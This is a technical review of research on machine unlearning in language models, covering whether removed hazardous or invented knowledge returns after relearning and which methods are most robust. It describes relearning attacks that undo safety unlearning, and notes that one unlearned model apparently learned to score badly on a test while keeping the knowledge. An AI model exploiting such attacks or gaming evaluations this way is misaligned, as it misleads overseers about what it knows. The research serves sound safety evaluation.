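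The recovery rate makes unlearning look slightly worse than it is because it counts correct guesses as recovered knowledge. Suppose the original model scores 70% after retraining. A recovery rate of 88% then means the unlearned model scores about 62%. But guessing among four options would score 25%, which is already a recovery rate of 36%. If we count only accuracy above chance, the recovery rate falls only from 88% to about 81%.

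### The birthdays that did not come back

For the birthdays, by contrast, the recovery rate was below 35% for gradient difference and training on incorrect answers, though it stayed high for RMU. The researchers also retrained a model that had never seen any of the birthdays, and it scored at most 31.2% on the birthdays it was tested on. If the fine-tuned model knew nearly all of them, a recovery rate below 35% is about what we would expect from a model that had lost them completely.

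This result replaced an earlier one. In the first version of the dataset, a few names appeared more than once with different birthdays, and retraining seemed to recover the forgotten facts after every method. A reviewer's question led Deeb and Roger to find the duplicates and replace them with unique names. The facts then no longer came back after two of the three methods. The results for pretrained knowledge didn't depend on this dataset.

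The corrected result makes the other three more convincing, because it shows that retraining on T doesn't automatically produce correct answers on V. The test can also detect hidden facts a model learned in fine-tuning. In a separate experiment, the researchers taught a model invented birthdays using only the first half of its layers, then unlearned some of them using only the second half, which left the stored facts untouched. Accuracy on the unlearned birthdays fell to 35%, but retraining raised it to 83%. So when the birthdays didn't return in the main experiment, it probably wasn't because the test can't recover this kind of fact.

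Success at removing newly added facts is also weak evidence about removing hazardous knowledge, which models mostly acquire in pretraining. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes shallow changes that are easy to reverse, as Jain and colleagues found with their wrappers. Another possible explanation is that random birthdays are isolated facts, unconnected to anything else in the model. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because the birthdays were both invented and recently learned. But the exact year of a historical event is also fairly isolated, and those facts did come back.

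The test could miss hidden facts. If a method hid each fact in its own way, retraining on some of them might not reveal the others.

### Pretrained and newly learned knowledge

Chew and colleagues compared the two kinds of knowledge more directly. They used the same NPO training to unlearn real faces and landmarks that models had learned in pretraining and fictitious ones added by fine-tuning. In two models, performance on the fictitious subjects collapsed during the first pass through the forget set, while performance on the real ones declined much more slowly.

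They also give a theoretical reason. A model can forget fine-tuned knowledge at no cost to anything else by going back to its weights from before the fine-tuning. For pretrained knowledge there is no such earlier version. Under their assumptions, lowering the score on the target knowledge by γ must lower the score on other knowledge by at least

μγ² / (2K²) − ε₀γ / K,

where μ, K and ε₀ are constants that describe the model and the training problem. The first term grows with the square of γ, so the more a model has to forget, the faster the minimum cost rises. The assumptions guarantee that this minimum is above zero, so the proposition doesn't independently show that forgetting is always costly. The experiment measures only how fast models forget, not whether the knowledge comes back.

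Many unlearning studies use TOFU, a benchmark of facts about fictitious authors that a model has to learn by fine-tuning before it can unlearn them. Even these facts can return. *Distance Is Not Enough* (Chen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) tested several methods on Llama 3.2 3B and measured extraction strength, which is high when a model needs only the first few words of an answer to produce the rest. The table shows results from the relearning test that restored the most in the unlearned models.

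| Model | Extraction strength before relearning | After relearning |
|---|---|---|
| Never trained on the forget set | 0.064 | 0.082 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.120 | 0.497 |
| Gradient difference | 0.195 | 0.553 |
| NPO | 0.082 | 0.281 |
| RMU | 0.054 | 0.755 |
| Forget-Retain Pruning | 0.068 | 0.147 |

RMU looked best before relearning and worst afterwards. *Spectral Unlearning* (2026) also reports a sharp rebound after RMU. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) found that models recovered rapidly on TOFU after unlearning by gradient ascent, NPO or training to say they don't know.

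These results don't contradict the birthday experiment. In the TOFU test, the retraining data included forgotten material, so the models could relearn some of it, while Deeb and Roger tested only facts kept out of retraining. RMU failed in both experiments, even at removing newly added facts. NPO did better on TOFU, and *Spectral Unlearning* found that a version of NPO with a different training algorithm stayed close to the never-exposed model throughout relearning.

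### Hazardous knowledge in 2026

In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, the most systematic comparison on hazardous topics, Ataee and Triantafillou (2026) applied 12 unlearning methods to Llama 3.1 8B, using the biology and cyber security parts of WMDP. They then gave 11 of the resulting models the same amount of relearning.

Models that had forgotten selectively regained a lot of accuracy. Those unlearned with RMU regained 27 percentage points, and those unlearned with a variant, Adaptive-RMU, regained 30. RMU had originally cut accuracy by 48%, or roughly 27 to 29 points, so relearning reversed nearly all of its effect. Models unlearned with the three other methods in this group, including NPO, also regained accuracy, with the smallest gain about 6 points. However, a model can only regain what it has lost, and one of these methods had cut accuracy by just 9%.

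The other six models regained about one point at most. Three had hardly changed, so they had nothing to recover, and the other three had collapsed. Gradient ascent, for instance, had raised the model's perplexity (the exponential of its prediction error) on ordinary Wikipedia text about a thousandfold. A researcher who looked only at the points regained could mistake either group for a success. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) describes the same choice between reversible unlearning and unlearning that does too much damage.

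More training might eventually turn suppression into removal. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) studied networks that learned an artificial grammar and then trained on a version with some rules deleted. The networks soon stopped using the deleted rules, but their internal representations changed much more slowly. During that lag, they could relearn the deleted rules much faster than an untrained network could learn them, except at the lowest level of the grammar. This advantage disappeared after long enough fine-tuning. Running unlearning on a real model for that long may not be practical if the model collapses first.

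Results also vary with the model and the test. Chen and colleagues applied RMU to Qwen 2.5 14B, which reduced its accuracy on the cyber security questions from 58.3% to 47.9%. Retraining on data that contained none of the forgotten material raised it to 55.2%, recovering 70% of the loss. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) tested NPO on Zephyr 7B, and relearning raised accuracy on the biology questions from 26% to 63%. With a hardened version of NPO, accuracy reached only 36% after relearning.

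Testing a method against a fixed amount of relearning can't show whether it would withstand more. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) varied the training conditions and found that, for every earlier method they tested, the model eventually reached their target of 60% on the biology questions. Some methods resisted relearning under one set of conditions but failed under another. These results fit Casper and colleagues' view that enough fine-tuning will undo any safeguard.

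These methods therefore differ in how quickly training can restore the knowledge. In theory, the number of training steps needed depends on how far the weights have to move and how sharply the error changes around them. Fine-tuning usually starts close to weights that perform well, so the distance is short. Rosati and colleagues built a defence that makes the error change so sharply that ordinary training breaks down, and it stopped the standard attacks. But they proved that an attacker who understands such a defence can restore fast training by making the model larger, using resources that grow only linearly with the model's size.

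Their result is better evidence about tamper resistance than about what the weights still contained. The original model scored 48% before any retraining, so to reach the 60% target, a model had to learn something new or get better at answering the questions. Even a model pretrained on filtered data eventually reached it. How much fast relearning can reveal about stored knowledge depends on how quickly a model never exposed to that knowledge would improve with the same training.

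### Why the changes are easy to reverse

Two research groups, one building on the other's earlier work, have traced the problem to where in a model's activations unlearning makes its changes. Activations are long lists of numbers, and most of their variation lies along a few directions, called dominant components. They vary only slightly along many other directions, called minor components.

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, found that standard unlearning mostly changes the dominant components. To see which changes last, they compared the activations before unlearning (h₀), after unlearning (hᵤ) and after relearning (hᵣ). For each direction v, they calculated

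recovery = (hᵤ − hᵣ) · v / (hᵤ − h₀) · v.

A value of 1 means that relearning completely reversed the change in that direction, and 0 means that it reversed none of it. Recovery was often above 90% in the dominant components and much lower in the minor ones.

Their simplified theory predicts this difference. After T steps of relearning, recovery in a direction with variance s² should be roughly 1 − e^(−c·s²·T), where c is a constant. If one direction has 100 times the variance of another, then by the time relearning has reversed 90% of the change in the first, it has reversed only about 2% in the second. The theory treats the network's response to small weight changes as linear, which is only approximately true.

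Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026), in *RepSelect*, reached a similar conclusion by looking at what the components represent. On hazardous biology text, the strongest components corresponded to general terms such as "virus" and "RNA" and common words such as "the", while the weaker ones responded to narrow technical details. The top 50 components accounted for 36% of the variation on the harmless text that the model was supposed to retain. Standard unlearning methods put 33% to 41% of the weight changes analysed into these components, and simulated relearning put 34% there. This helps explain why unlearning damages neighbouring knowledge and why training on other facts from the same field can reverse it.

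Both groups built methods that avoid the dominant components. Xiao and colleagues remove these components from the activations before calculating the unlearning error, so training has to change something else. They tested the method as Deeb and Roger did, by retraining the model on some of the facts and testing it on the rest. The table compares RMU with their most robust combination overall. The figures are the percentages of questions that Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly.

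| Facts | Original model | RMU, before and after retraining | Robust combination, before and after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber security | 57.6 | 28.7 → 54.6 | 25.9 → 31.6 |
| Biology | 64.0 | 26.7 → 49.8 | 22.8 → 26.4 |
| Years | 68.4 | 33.0 → 64.3 | 25.9 → 30.9 |

The robust combination also did much less damage than RMU. Its MMLU score stayed between 63.8% and 64.7%, compared with 65.1% for the original model, while RMU's fell to between 45.5% and 56.8%. But adding only the new step to RMU did little, lowering accuracy on cyber security after retraining from 54.6% to 53.9%. Most of the improvement came from combining the step with a different unlearning objective and an earlier filter by Sondej and Yang, which removes dominant components from the weight updates.

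Sondej and colleagues report that their method lowered the probability of the right answer after relearning by 4 to 40 times as much as the best of five standard methods, across three models and five datasets. They stopped each method once it had disturbed the model's handling of ordinary text by a small fixed amount. In their tests on hazardous biology with Llama 3.1 8B, the standard methods had barely unlearned anything by then, so weak unlearning, rather than strong recovery, explains much of the gap. When the target was a tendency to give answers that encourage animal abuse, the standard methods matched the new one at first, but relearning completely reversed their effect.

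Chen and colleagues developed a more drastic method, the Forget-Retain Pruning in the TOFU table, which sets weights to zero if they matter much more for the forget set than for the retain set. On the cyber security questions, accuracy was 42.9% after pruning and 41.7% after retraining without the forgotten material, so none of the lost accuracy came back. Pruning also lowered the MMLU score by 12 points. They found that robustness depended much more on which weights had moved than on the total distance they had moved.

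These methods show that unlearning need not be fragile, but it is too early to say that they remove knowledge. If minor components hold details specific to each fact, a method that changes them may come close to hiding each fact separately. Retraining on other facts could then fail to reveal knowledge that is still in the model.

### How much of the recovery is real?

Nearly all the WMDP results above are multiple-choice scores, and a model can pick the right option without being able to give any useful information about it. In one small check, an intervention on the activations of unlearned versions of Llama 3 8B raised their scores on the biology questions. Among the answers that changed from wrong to right, only 40% came with reasoning that supported them in the model unlearned with RMU, and 47% in the model unlearned with a variant of RMU. The other explanations contradicted the answer,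 made no sense or gave it no support.

The other answers weren't necessarily lucky guesses. In the same check, only 60% to 63% of the answers that these models had gotten right all along came with sound reasoning. Contradictory explanations were several times as common as in the original model. Unlearning seems to have damaged the models' ability to explain their answers, even on questions where the intervention made no difference. The samples were small, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

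The same set of models shows that a score can rise for other reasons. A version made with gradient difference went from 26% to 54% on the biology questions after fine-tuning on unrelated material. But its MMLU score also rose, from 25% to 55%, so the fine-tuning had restored the model's general ability, including its biology. A version made with NPO wrote incoherent text in response to any question, yet an intervention raised its score from 27% to 56%.

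Even the incoherent model may still contain the information by Deeb and Roger's definition. If the answers can't be guessed from the wording of the options, a score of 56% on four-option questions means that something in the weights favours the correct answers. But someone who needed step-by-step help would get very little from that model. A recovered multiple-choice score is therefore better evidence that knowledge has survived than that a model has become dangerous again.

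## Does fast relearning prove that the knowledge was still stored?

Fast relearning alone proves little, because models can also learn new facts quickly. In *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, Zhou (2026) taught invented facts to a 1.5-billion-parameter language model. The model needed a median of about four training updates to learn the right answer for facts it had never seen, so someone who watched only the retraining could easily mistake new learning for remembering.

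The retraining data can also contain the answers. In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) made models unlearn a set of news articles, then retrained them on a small part of that set. They scored how closely each model's continuations matched the original text. The model scored 56.3 before unlearning, while two unlearned versions scored 73.2 and 78.9 after retraining, so the retraining had probably taught them some of the text as well as reviving what they had stored.

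A relearning test therefore needs a control. Researchers can give the same training to a model that was never exposed to the knowledge, or they can test facts that the retraining data leave out.

### Counting what the retraining adds

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose a way to measure, in bits, what a model takes from its training data. They record the model's prediction error on each example just before it trains on that example, and add up these errors. They then subtract what the same number of new examples would cost the finished model:

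absorbed information = sum of errors at first sight − n × final error on new examples,

where n is the number of examples. This counts only information that helps with examples the model hasn't trained on.

Suppose a forget set contains 1,000 unrelated facts, each with eight equally likely answers. A model that has never seen these facts has an error of three bits on each new one, however many it has already learned, because learning one fact doesn't help it predict another. Its errors add up to 3,000 bits, but its absorbed information is zero because its error on any further fact is still three bits. Now suppose another model has all the facts in its weights, and training on ten of them is enough to bring back the rest. Its errors add up to only 30 bits. The other 990 facts carry 2,970 bits, far more than the model could have learned from ten examples.

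If a model improves a lot after absorbing very little information, that suggests the knowledge was already there. The inference is weaker for skills. Donoway and colleagues point out that a single example can eliminate many possible rules at once, so a model that has never used a rule may still learn it almost immediately.

### Retraining without the answers

Deeb and Roger kept the tested facts out of the retraining data. In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) went further and retrained without any of the forgotten data. They used image classifiers small enough that they could also train a model never exposed to the forgotten data.

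In one test, Siddiqui and colleagues tried to make image classifiers forget 500 atypical airplane pictures, a tenth of the airplanes in a standard collection. After unlearning, the classifiers labelled about 50% of these pictures correctly. Fine-tuning them only on the other training pictures raised accuracy on the forgotten ones to nearly 100%, across a wide variety of unlearning methods. A classifier trained from scratch without the forgotten pictures stayed at 50% after the same fine-tuning.

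Neither objection explains this result, because the retraining data didn't contain the answers and the never-exposed classifier shows that general skill at recognising airplanes was not enough. The original classifiers must have memorized these pictures, and the unlearned ones still held that information.

The choice of atypical pictures was important because a never-exposed classifier can recognise an ordinary airplane without having seen that particular picture. On typical examples, the unlearned classifiers behaved much like the never-exposed one. The experiment also had an exact list of what the classifiers should forget, which nobody has for hazardous biology.

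Language models can recover in a similar way. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) describes unlearned models that regained forgotten content after training on harmless data that didn't contain it, and attributes the recovery to syntax.

### Imitating a never-exposed model

Lee and colleagues found with their bilingual model that a model can relearn quickly even when it behaves almost exactly like one that was never exposed to the knowledge. They ran the same experiment with arithmetic, and both versions included a second control.

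In the language version, the models had 100 million parameters. The bilingual model had trained on a billion tokens of English and a billion tokens of Korean, and the never-exposed model only on the English. The researchers trained the bilingual model to match the never-exposed model's predictions, and did the same with a copy that started from random weights. They then retrained all three models on about 8 million tokens of Korean, less than 1% of the Korean in the bilingual model's original training.

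The arithmetic version used models with 300 million parameters. The original model learned all four operations. The never-exposed model learned only addition and subtraction, and it trained on extra English text in place of multiplication and division.

In both versions, the model that once had the ability relearned it much faster than the other two at every learning rate tested. The fresh copy had also processed Korean text during the matching, but it relearned at about the same speed as the never-exposed model. The matching procedure therefore doesn't explain the difference, and two models with almost identical outputs can have very different things in their weights.

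It is less clear what the weights had kept. A model that still has useful representations of Korean characters, word endings and grammar could relearn the language quickly without remembering any fact it had read in Korean. Lee and colleagues measured average prediction error on Korean text, which can't show whether the model had kept such facts or only the representations. The arithmetic version doesn't settle the question either. Its multiplication problems used whole numbers from 1 to 20, which gives only 400 pairs, so the model could have memorized a table or learned a procedure. The retraining data also included worked multiplication problems, so the experiment didn't test whether the model could recall products it had not just been shown.

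The amount of training is also a possible confound. The original models were trained twice, first on their data and then to match the never-exposed model, while the other models were trained only once. Longer training might make a network a better learner in general. Comparing the original models with a model trained for just as long on other material would have tested this.

### Three histories for one fact

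Zhou looked for traces of individual facts. The experiment used 576 invented facts, such as "Myrorak's element is zoridium", each with eight possible answers. The model, Qwen2.5 1.5B, met each fact in one of three ways:

- In the "learned" history, it read that Myrorak's element is zoridium.
- In the "control" history, it read about Myrorak and about zoridium, but never together. Myrorak had a registry code, and zoridium was the element of something called Dalooq.
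- In the "wrong" history, it read that Myrorak's element is queltrium.

Zhou rotated the facts between histories in separate runs so that differences in difficulty would cancel out. All the models then trained on about 3,000 other facts without any reminders, which made them partly forget the original ones. Zhou picked a point where this forgetting was greatest, retrained the models on the correct facts, and tested them with new wording on 192 facts set aside for this purpose.

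The models learned the facts faster if they had learned them before. Over the early updates, the log-odds of the right answer rose by an average of 0.177 nats more in these models than in the control models, an extra gain that multiplies the odds by about 1.19. The difference was positive in all three runs. Familiarity with the words can't explain the difference, because the control models had also seen the name and the answer.

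The wrong history tests whether the learned models gained more simply because they had practised answering questions about Myrorak's element. Models in this history had the same practice with a different answer, but they gained no more than the control models (average difference −0.002 nats). This is evidence against the practice explanation, but it isn't conclusive, because the competing answer may have cancelled out a benefit from practice.

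The saving in training time was small. Models in the learned history needed about 0.69 fewer updates than those in the control history to give the right answer 90% of the probability among the eight options. That is about 18% of the 3.7 to 4.0 updates needed for a completely new fact. The interval around this percentage included zero in one of the three runs.

The 18% also partly reflects knowledge that was still measurable before retraining. At that point, the log-odds of the right answer were about 0.4 nats higher in the learned history than in the control history, which makes the odds about 1.5 times as high. The count of updates doesn't correct for this head start, whereas the 0.177-nat figure measures each model's improvement from its own starting point. The 0.177-nat advantage stayed positive after two statistical adjustments for the head start, although Zhou warns that neither adjustment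 is decisive.

Zhou also tried to make the models forget more completely. One procedure reduced the head start to about 0.09 nats, but only by damaging the models so badly that they performed at chance in both histories, which would have made a comparison meaningless.

This is the most direct evidence that relearning speed can show that a particular fact is still stored, and not just background knowledge that makes the fact easier to relearn. But it comes from one small model and from invented facts that the model had only recently learned. Those facts also faded through ordinary further training, so the experiment doesn't measure what an unlearning method would leave behind.

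### Reading the weights directly

In very small networks, researchers can look for the stored knowledge directly. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (Kodama, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) studies two-layer networks trained on logical rules. For example, a network might take 16 true-or-false inputs and have to answer yes if all the inputs in any one of four groups are true. One group might be inputs 0, 3, 7 and 9, and each group is a separate rule. Earlier work had shown that such networks represent the rules as visible patterns in their first-layer weights.

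Kodama and colleagues erased a rule in three ways: gradient ascent, task vectors and distillation. The task-vector method trains the network further on the rule, records how the weights change, and then moves the original weights in the opposite direction. Distillation trains a new network to imitate the original on data that leave out the rule. The researchers chose settings that reduced recognition of the erased rule to zero in a test case while preserving recognition of the other rules.

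They then compared the weights with those of the original network. The table gives the average cosine distance, which is 0 if two sets of weights point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles. The last two columns show the results of retraining the networks on only the erased rule or only the other rules. A rule counted as recovered when the network recognised 80% of the cases that satisfied it.

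| Method | Cosine distance from original weights | Median rounds to recover, trained on the erased rule | Share recovered within 60 rounds, trained on other rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.000 to 0.002 | 7 | 46% |
| Task vector | 0.004 to 0.017 | 10 | 83% |
| Distillation | 0.989 to 1.013 | 17 | 0% |

Gradient ascent and task vectors barely changed the patterns that encode the rules. The networks no longer recognised the erased rule, but the knowledge was still visible in those patterns. Retraining on unrelated rules often restored recognition, especially when the rules shared some inputs.

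The gap between the methods depended on the retraining data. When the data contained only the erased rule, the networks that still had it recovered in roughly half the time the distilled networks took, a modest advantage given that their weights had barely changed. When the data mixed the erased rule with the others, the networks erased by gradient ascent or task vectors recovered in a median of 9 or 10 rounds, but none of the distilled networks recovered within 60 rounds. Kodama and colleagues suggest that the distilled networks had encoded the other rules in a way that left little room for another. A network can therefore relearn a rule slowly either because it no longer stores the rule or because it has trouble learning it.

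Kodama and colleagues also checked whether retraining brought the rule back because the weights happened to move that way at random. After erasure with task vectors, the share of the movement that lay along the line between the original and erased weights averaged between 0.91 and 1.00. A random direction among four weights would average about 0.42. This suggests that training on other rules systematically reverses the erasure, although the measure doesn't distinguish movement toward the original weights from movement away from them.

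The definition of recovery ignores false alarms, so a network that started answering yes too often could count as recovered. That is less likely to be the whole explanation, because the same retraining on other rules did not make the distilled networks count as recovered. A bigger limitation is that nobody can read virology facts in a large model's weights this way.

### What hidden states can keep

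In larger models, researchers can examine hidden states, the network's internal activations. Reisizadeh and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, a model's output can reveal almost none of the sensitive information that its hidden states still hold.

The argument depends on how a language model chooses its next token. Its last layer multiplies the final hidden state R by a matrix W and adds a fixed list of numbers, which gives every token a score. The model then converts the scores into probabilities, which don't change if every score rises by the same amount. The hidden state can therefore contain information along a direction that affects all the scores equally, without changing the output.

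Let S be the sensitive content of the correct answer, C the text so far, and Z the next token. Let μ be the average position along the hidden direction for a given S. The two bounds are

I(S; R) ≥ ½ log(1 + N(μ) / τ²) and I(S; Z | C) ≤ ε² · Var(μ).

N(μ) is the entropy power of μ, which measures how widely μ is spread, and τ² is the variance of random noise along the direction. ε measures how unequally the direction affects the scores. If μ follows a bell curve with variance 9, τ² is 1 and ε is 0.01, the hidden state contains at least 1.66 bits of information about the content, and the output contains at most about 0.0013 bits.

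The proof covers one decoding step and assumes that the noise along the direction follows a bell curve. It also assumes that this noise and the rest of the variation in the hidden state are independent of both the text so far and the sensitive content. An ordinary language model doesn't meet this assumption because it calculates its hidden state from the text, with no independent noise. The first bound is also uninformative when S has a limited number of possible values, such as the years in which an event might have happened, because the entropy power is then zero. The basic idea still applies in that case, since the hidden state can hold nearly one bit if two possible years produce positions that are far apart compared with the noise.

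A deeper problem is that S varies in Reisizadeh and colleagues' version because different questions have different answers, whereas Deeb and Roger ask how the weights would differ if the answer to the same question were different. In the former version, a hidden state that only identifies the question holds information about the answer, because someone with an answer key could look it up. This is true even if the model was never exposed to the answer. The theorem therefore shows why a hidden state can hold information about the answer when the output reveals little, but it can't show that the model has stored the answer.

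Their experiments come closer to testing this. For each layer of an unlearned model, they trained a new output layer, called a probe, to produce the forgotten answers from that layer's hidden states. They trained the probe on 80% of the questions and tested it on the rest. One question was when Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish. Models unlearned with three different methods answered 2004, 2001 and 2000, but probes on an earlier layer of all three gave the correct year, 2005. The probes also recovered substantial information about hazardous biology from models whose own answers revealed almost none.

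Reisizadeh and colleagues didn't report running the probes on a model that had never seen the forgotten material, so it is hard to tell how much of this information was stored. Such a model may score well above zero. On TOFU, a benchmark of fictitious authors, *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (2025) found that a model never trained on the forgotten authors frequently gave correct answers about them, including some that were hard to infer. This is probably because the forgotten authors resemble the ones it was trained on.

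### Can hidden states predict recovery?

Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Measure, Don't Optimize*, included a never-exposed model when they examined 398 unlearned models on TOFU. They gave each model prompts about a forgotten author that didn't contain the author's name. When the model failed to say the name, they translated its hidden states into words and checked whether part of the name was among the ten strongest candidates. They scored each model by

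(unlearned rate − never-exposed rate) / (original rate − never-exposed rate),

where each rate is the share of these prompts on which part of the name appeared. A score of 1 means that the name is as accessible as it was before unlearning, and 0 means that it is no more accessible than in a never-exposed model.

In 85% of the unlearned models, the name was more accessible than in the never-exposed model, and the median score was 0.69. The median was 0.88 for RMU and 0 for NPO, which fits the earlier TOFU results, where relearning restored far more after RMU than after NPO.

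Song and colleagues then retrained a selection of these models on some of the forgotten authors and tested them on others. They retrained the never-exposed model in the same way and subtracted its recovery rate from those of the other models. Models with higher scores before retraining recovered faster and more fully, but the scores couldn't predict which facts would return. The measure may therefore reflect how much unlearning changed the model overall more than whether the model still holds a given fact. It also mainly detects authors' names, which a model can keep without the facts attached to them.

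Training a model to get a low score did lower the score, but the model recovered more after retraining, apparently because it had learned to do badly on the test without losing the knowledge. Reisizadeh and colleagues had more success when they trained models against their own probes. On the news articles, their method scored 26.8 for verbatim recall after retraining, compared with 39.5 for the next best method, although on TOFU it only tied with NPO. It may have worked better than training for a low score because they optimised the probes against the model during unlearning, which makes the probes harder to evade than a fixed test.

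Relearning speed could fail in the same way if developers optimise for it. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) treats slow relearning as a measure of success and builds an unlearning method around it. But slow relearning doesn't prove removal. In *UNO* (2025), which tested image generators, unlearned models relearned a forgotten handwritten digit less readily than a never-exposed model learned it. A network that is unusually slow to learn one particular digit still holds information about what it was supposed to forget. The result was the opposite for photographs of faces, where the unlearned models' output of the forgotten attribute rose 1.3 to 1.5 times as much as the never-exposed model's over the same 50 updates.

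### How large is the trace?

An 18% saving and near-instant recovery can both be evidence of stored information, but they differ greatly in size. Siddiqui and colleagues' classifiers regained almost all of the forgotten labels without being retrained on any of them. Zhou's model saved less than one update per fact, and only when the retraining data contained that fact.

An attacker who retrains a model on the sentence "Myrorak's element is zoridium" already knows the answer, so needing a smaller update gives them almost no advantage. They would gain something new if retraining also recovered facts that were missing from the retraining data. Relearning a skill can be dangerous even if the data do contain examples of it, because a small set of examples may restore an ability that goes far beyond them. Lee and colleagues' results make this a reasonable concern, whether their models had kept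 facts or only features that made Korean and multiplication easier to learn.

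## Does capacity predict how much survives?

In current models, how much dangerous knowledge survives unlearning depends less on capacity than on the unlearning method and how often each fact appeared in the training data. A network with no room left can learn something new only by giving up something old. Capacity would therefore help predict what survives if dangerous knowledge filled a large part of the model, because further training might crowd it out. In current models, it takes up far too little room for that.

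### How much room a hazardous subject needs

Allen-Zhu and Li's guess about Wikipedia and textbooks gives a way to estimate the size of a subject from the amount of text about it. Dividing their 14 billion bits by 20.5 billion words gives at most about 0.68 bits per word.

Suppose everything worth knowing about a hazardous subject fills ten million words, or a hundred books of 100,000 words each. At this rate, those words contain at most 6.8 million bits, about 0.05% of the 14 billion bits that a 7-billion-parameter model could store at 2 bits per parameter. A network with 3.4 million parameters could hold it all, if it held nothing else.

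The 0.68 bits and the 14 billion are rough estimates, and technical text may be denser than average. The table uses the capacity results described earlier to show how the share changes under less favourable assumptions.

| Assumption | Size of the subject (bits) | Capacity (bits) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original estimate | 6.8 million | 14 billion | 0.05% |
| Each fact appears only 100 times in training | 6.8 million | 7 billion | 0.1% |
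| Developers round the weights to 4 bits | 6.8 million | 4.9 billion | 0.14% |
| The model stores the text word for word, at 17 bits per token | 220 million | 14 billion | 1.6% |
| Each fact appears 100 times among mostly junk text | 6.8 million | 0.35 billion | 1.9% |

The subject would take up a large share of the model's capacity, 63%, only if the last two assumptions both held. But a model that learned so little from its training data would be unlikely to store a hundred books word for word. The estimate also leaves out skills, which nobody knows how to count in bits.

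So lack of room doesn't keep such knowledge out of a model or push it out later. Whether the model has learned the subject depends on its training. But there is some evidence that recall fails more often than storage does. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) compared facts from the least-viewed and most-viewed fifths of Wikipedia pages. It found that models such as Gemini 3 Pro had stored the rare facts at nearly the same rate as the popular ones, but had more trouble recalling them. Every fact was on Wikipedia, so the result may not hold for a detail from a single specialist paper.

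However, a model might have no unused capacity, even if a given body of knowledge would fill only a small share of the total. Large models train on far more text than they can store, with a 2,000-fold gap in Morris and colleagues' example. If a model is already full, new knowledge would have to replace something.

### Models trained close to saturation

This does happen in small models. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) pretrained a model with 6 million parameters on 100 billion tokens, or about 17,000 tokens per parameter, and a second model on only 20 tokens per parameter. They then fine-tuned both on Spanish and measured how much English each lost.

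Ordinary fine-tuning makes models forget even when they have plenty of room, because nothing in the training rewards them for keeping what they know. To separate this from a shortage of room, Marek and colleagues used replay, which means mixing in text like the model's earlier training data. They trained the models to minimise

L(new text) + λ · L(replay),

where the second term measures how far the model's predictions on the replay text have moved from the original model's, and λ sets how heavily this counts. They didn't need the original data, because a frozen copy of the model could generate the replay text.

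With replay, the lightly trained model improved at Spanish without getting worse at English, but the heavily trained one could improve at Spanish only by losing English. Changing λ only adjusted that tradeoff. In a broader comparison, every model reached the target for Spanish when λ was low, but forgot a lot of English. When λ was high, the small or heavily trained models failed to reach the target within 100 passes through the data. Among models that were equally good at predicting their pretraining text, the larger ones forgot less.

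Replay made more difference than size. Marek and colleagues taught a 2-million-parameter model addition, digit reversal, sorting and modular addition, one after another. Without replay, its accuracy on the earlier tasks collapsed each time it learned a new one, but with replay it forgot nothing. The retain set in unlearning similarly helps preserve the model's other knowledge. If the retain set covers material close to the hazardous subject, such as general biology, it may also preserve part of what the developer wants to remove.

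It is uncertain which deployed models are close to saturation. Marek and colleagues note that training compute is used most efficiently at 7 to 20 tokens per parameter, but that developers train some small models on up to 60,000 so that they are cheap to run. SmolLM3, which has 3 billion parameters, was pretrained on a total of about 11.2 trillion tokens, or about 3,700 per parameter. A trillion-parameter model would need 17 quadrillion tokens to reach 17,000 per parameter, about 1,500 times SmolLM3's pretraining data. The models most likely to be close to saturation are therefore very small ones, such as those meant for phones.

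Tokens per parameter is only a rough guide, though. Most of the experiments used models with no more than 46 million parameters, and Marek and colleagues inferred how much capacity was in use from the models' size and prediction error, without measuring the stored information. The only deployed model they tested was Llama 3.2 1B, which they trained to write Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. With replay, it learned Verilog while its scores on three tests of science and general knowledge barely fell, so it still seems to have had spare capacity.

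Heavy training may also make models fragile for reasons unrelated to capacity. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* that a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model pretrained on 3 trillion tokens did over 2% worse on several benchmarks after instruction tuning than a version pretrained on 2.3 trillion. They attribute this to the weights becoming more sensitive to any change as pretraining continues. Sensitivity is a less natural explanation for Marek and colleagues' result, because replay directly penalises accidental damage, but their experiments don't rule it out.

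### What overwriting removes

Even in a full model, overwriting would be a poor way to remove a particular subject. If new knowledge replaced old knowledge at random in a full 7-billion-parameter model, the model would have to take in 7 billion bits of new knowledge, or about 10 billion words at the rate above, to lose half of the hazardous subject. It would also lose half of everything else it had known.

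Real training overwrites some kinds of facts more than others, but not dangerous ones in particular. *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) examined what happens to other facts when a model learns an updated one. After a related update, the model was more likely to get a fact wrong that it had previously gotten right if the fact was about something that many other facts refer to. A fact's connections to other facts have no obvious relation to how dangerous it is.

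Wrong answers also don't show that anything has been overwritten. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, taught Qwen3 4B twenty invented facts, one at a time. One was that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. At 2 bits per parameter, this model could hold 8 billion bits, so twenty facts can't have filled it. Yet when they taught each fact by repeating one statement, the model afterwards answered only 1% of questions about the first nineteen correctly. When they taught each fact through 24 varied examples, it answered 46% correctly.

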